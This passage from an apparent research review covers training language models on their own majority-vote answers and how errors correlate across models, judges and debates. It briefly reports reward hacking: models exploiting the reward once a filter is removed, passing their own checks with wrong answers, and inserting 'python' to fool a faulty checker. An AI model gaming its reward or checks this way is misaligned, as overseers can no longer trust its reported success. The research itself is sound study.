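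In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) discard questions on which the majority among the model's answers is either very strong or weak. Starting from 500 mathematics problems, their model writes new problems throughout training and learns from the majority vote among its own answers to those that pass the filter. After three rounds, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 47.6% to 52.6% on MATH-500, compared with 49.7% after one round of training on 7,500 problems with gold labels. After one round each, training with gold labels was ahead by about a point. On a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, three rounds of the method raised the score from 34.0% to 35.1%, while gold labels raised it to 36.1%. Fang and colleagues report that the model began to exploit the reward when they removed the filter.

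Yang and colleagues give confident samples more weight in the vote and reduce the influence of questions with very few different answers. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 53.3% with this method, compared with 51.6% with ordinary majority-vote training and 78.7% with training on the gold labels.

Zhang and colleagues instead stop each chain of reasoning at several points and check whether the chain's own final answer is already the most probable of the sampled answers. On a broad set of exam questions, it was at 82% of the points in chains that ended in a right answer and 24% in chains that ended in a wrong one. Training with a reward based on this difference beat majority-vote training on MATH-500 by less than half a point for each of their three models, though the share of correct rewards fell less during training.

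Preparing the model beforehand made more difference in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. Without it, Llama 3.2 3B gained nothing from a majority-vote reward. The same reward produced substantial gains after they trained the model further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for about 43,500 problems. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't work. But they kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so the preparation itself used gold labels.

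Other safeguards check answers against something besides the model's own preferences. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round. Its method checks answers with software tools so that the wrong answer can lose its lead.

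He and colleagues rewarded a model based on its own checks of its answers to a puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic. Early in training, the share of correct rewards dropped as the model learned to produce wrong answers that passed its own checks. That share then recovered to above half, while the number of puzzles the model solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to more than 80%. The version without instruction tuning improved with only one of the two checking prompts.

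## Measurements of whether a model's errors are shared

Agreement is strong evidence of truth only if errors are unlikely to coincide. Researchers have measured two ways language models' errors might do so. A model's errors on different questions could push its training in the same direction, which matters when it learns from its own majority answers. Different models could also make the same error on one question, which matters when models vote, debate or check each other's work.

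### How errors combine in a training update

An answer's gradient is the direction of change in a model's weights that raises the answer's probability fastest. In the training runs described earlier, the program scales each sampled answer's gradient according to how its reward compares with the group's average, adds the results across a batch of questions, and moves the weights a small step in the direction of the sum. A wrong majority answer to one question therefore affects only part of that sum.

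Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that such errors do lasting harm only if they point the same way. They measure this with the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If B gradients each have length s and the average cosine between them is ρ, their sum has length

s × √(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

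The sum grows with the square root of B when ρ is 0, and in proportion to B for large batches when ρ is above 0. For example, suppose each question's correct gradient has length 1 and the average cosine between these gradients is 0.02. Suppose also that the majority is wrong on 40% of the questions, and that each wrong majority adds an error of length 1 that is unrelated to the other errors.

| Questions in the batch | Length of correct sum | Length of summed errors | Errors relative to correct sum |
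|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 17 | 6.3 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 1,418 | 63 | 0.04 |

The errors matter less as the batch grows, even though 40% of the labels are still wrong. If the errors had an average cosine of 0.02 with one another, the last column would level off at 0.4.

### Majority votes and gold labels on five models

Wilson and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used these answers to compute the updates that gold labels and majority votes would each produce. Most of each gradient is specific to its question, so even two gold-label updates point in different directions when they come from different questions. They therefore split the questions into halves and used the match between the gold-label updates from the two halves as their standard.

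| Model | Cosine, gold and gold | Cosine, majority vote and gold | Estimate without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

The last column estimates the cosine between majority-vote and gold-label updates for an unlimited number of questions, and the estimate can exceed 1 by chance. All five 95% intervals include 1, so the two kinds of update point in the same direction within measurement error. Some difference is still possible, since the interval for the smaller Llama model extends down to 0.92, an angle of 23 degrees.

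The updates matched even though only 34% of the majority answers in the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base were correct. The errors on different questions had an average cosine below 0.0005, about the same as for random rewards. The gold-label gradients had an average cosine of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on the others.

These comparisons leave out 92 of the 256 questions in that batch, because every sampled answer to them got the same gold reward. Gold labels contribute nothing to the update on such questions, but majority votes often do. When Wilson and colleagues included them, the estimated cosine was 0.985, still within error of 1. However, the part of the batch's update that pointed away from the gold direction grew from 43% to 75% of the length of the gold-label update. A single batch can therefore contain a lot of noise even though the errors cancel on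 average.

A wrong label also has little immediate effect on its own question. The majority answer was wrong on 76 questions in the comparison, and the majority-vote update made correct answers more probable on 82% of them. In batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. This share understates the question's influence, because the measure of change grows with the square of the step. The highest share among the Qwen models, 0.38%, corresponds to an influence about 6% as strong as the whole batch's.

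### Error rate and error pattern

Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the gold rewards. If each reward has a 30% chance of being flipped, a correct answer earns 0.7 on average and an incorrect one 0.3. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the expected update is 40% as long but points in the same direction. For comparison, they flipped the same share of rewards by a single rule based on length, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. The table gives the estimated cosine with the gold-label update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

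| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips did not change the update's direction, but the common rule eventually turned it away from the gold direction. Rewards that favour the same kind of answer on every question also had a cosine below 1 with the gold direction: 0.98 for a reward model trained on preferences, 0.90 for a confidence reward and −0.42 for a reward based only on length.

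Full training runs show a similar contrast. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with deliberate faults. Random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", training collapsed, because the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that accuracy with this fault ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. The initial error rate did not predict this, since training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Rare, scattered errors can therefore become common and shared once a model learns to trigger them.

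Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of errors in a reward matters more than their rate. Their review also shows that models aren't always robust to random errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, although the calculation above predicts only slower learning. In another study, flipping 10% of individual rewards reduced performance by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points.

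Training on labels taken from a model's own mistakes can also hurt performance. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training on wrong answers generated by models, after a check to remove any that were right. Gupta and Joshi report that using only such labels lowered the score on MATH-500 by 9 points. This is consistent with the argument of Wilson and colleagues, which requires some correct votes to supply the shared signal.

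### Why gold labels still win, and why single questions lock in

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of questions, once with each kind of reward. After 20 steps, they compared accuracy on MATH-500.

| Measure | Gain from majority votes | Gain from gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of the majority of 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

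Training on majority votes brought 90% of the improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in majority answers. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those (20%), whereas drawing new samples without further training would have changed about 7%. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

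Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap with gold labels, so noise within each batch probably doesn't explain it. Errors may build up over successive updates. The average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for gold-label updates. This small shared component made the total error grow slightly faster than a random walk. A training run can therefore end in a different place from the gold-label run even if each update points in nearly the right direction.

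The training runs lasted just 26 steps and used one Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even from rewards unrelated to correctness. All the questions were mathematical. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training to fail where the same misconception affects many questions, but they didn't test this.

Wilson and colleagues also expect errors to accumulate when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly. That would reconcile their results with those of Hwang and colleagues, who found that a model's answer to a single question often becomes fixed on a wrong one. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps of 256 questions each, which used fewer than 7,000 of the 29,000 available, so no question had to appear twice. Hwang and colleagues trained on the same questions for 300 steps.

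As a rough illustration, suppose a question's own votes always push its answer the same way with a strength of 6, while the other questions push with a strength of 100 in unrelated directions. After one step, the question's own votes hardly matter. After 300 steps, their pushes add up to 1,800, while the others add up to only about 1,730 because they partly cancel out. The model can then get stuck on a wrong answer to that question even while training improves its answers to other questions. If the model instead collapses into giving the same answer to everything, all the questions share the error.

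### How far the comparison with witnesses goes

Unrelated errors tend to cancel in both a vote and a training update, but errors with a common cause don't, however many witnesses or questions there are. So we can't tell from the error rate alone whether adding more will help.

But the proofs about witnesses and Wilson and colleagues' result concern different kinds of shared error. The proofs give the probability that an answer is true when several reports address the same question, while the result concerns errors on different questions and gives the direction in which a model learns. Errors can be shared in one sense and unrelated in the other. For example, a model might answer 37 in 14 of 16 samples when the right answer is 41, and 9 in 14 of 16 samples on another problem when the right answer is 12. The samples for each problem are like witnesses who share a mistake, so their agreement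 is misleading. Yet making 37 more probable on the first problem and 9 more probable on the second may require unrelated changes to the model's weights, which largely cancel in a big batch.

The update could then improve the model even though both majority answers are wrong. So evidence that training on majority votes improves a model is no reason to trust its majority answer to a particular question.

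### Errors shared between models

Different models answering the same question are closer to Lewis's witnesses, especially if they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

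We can use these figures to calculate how likely two models are to be right when they agree. Suppose each model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would be right in 94% of the cases where they agreed. If they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, this would fall to 90%. If they also tended to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.4, it would fall to 85%.

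Pairs of models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for such similarities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, after correcting for how often accurate models agree simply because they are right and comparing each model only with similarly accurate ones from other developers.

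When one model grades another, a judge that shares the other model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher scores, even after adjusting for accuracy.

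### Votes among different models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral towards another. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority opinion of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. In a similar study, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21, which makes ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

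The nine-model vote in Kohli's study was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other data sets, the best model beat the vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even larger overlap in errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires gold labels and voting doesn't.

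Even pairwise correlations can understate how often models all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 problems from MATH-500 and found that all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Voting can't get these problems right, because no model gives the correct answer. With so few such problems, the estimate is imprecise, and Chen's 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

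Voting across models can still beat voting among repeated samples from one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares two ways of choosing among twelve answers from a single model, by that model's most common answer or by agreement with other models. The second method did better on all seven tests, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to less correlated errors, although other models can also contribute knowledge that the first one lacks.

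Choosing diverse models for a majority vote reduces its errors a little further. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shorten their responses together. Groups of five chosen for diversity gave wrong majority answers to 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for equally capable groups. The selection used only responses to unrelated chat prompts, so it didn't require any questions with known answers.

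### Debate and hidden agreement

Models in a debate read each other's arguments before giving a final answer, so their final answers are not independent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares groups of three agents that debated with groups in which each agent reconsidered its own answer separately. Debate improved accuracy only slightly over an initial vote. Compared with separate reflection, it raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

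Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that accuracy could fall during a debate, as models abandoned right answers to agree with others. In a sample of 100 failed debates from *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), 65 failed mainly because the agents reinforced each other's false assumptions. The sample includes only failed debates, so it doesn't show how often debate helps.

Using models from different families may not reduce shared errors by much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept one is

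p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with probes that read each model's activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because some of the models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were less accurate.

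They also found a way to detect some shared errors without gold labels. Each model judges a pair of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the shared error. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the data set. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, it caught between 5% and 77%. Training a model to answer such pairs consistently can therefore remove the contradictions that reveal shared errors without correcting the errors.
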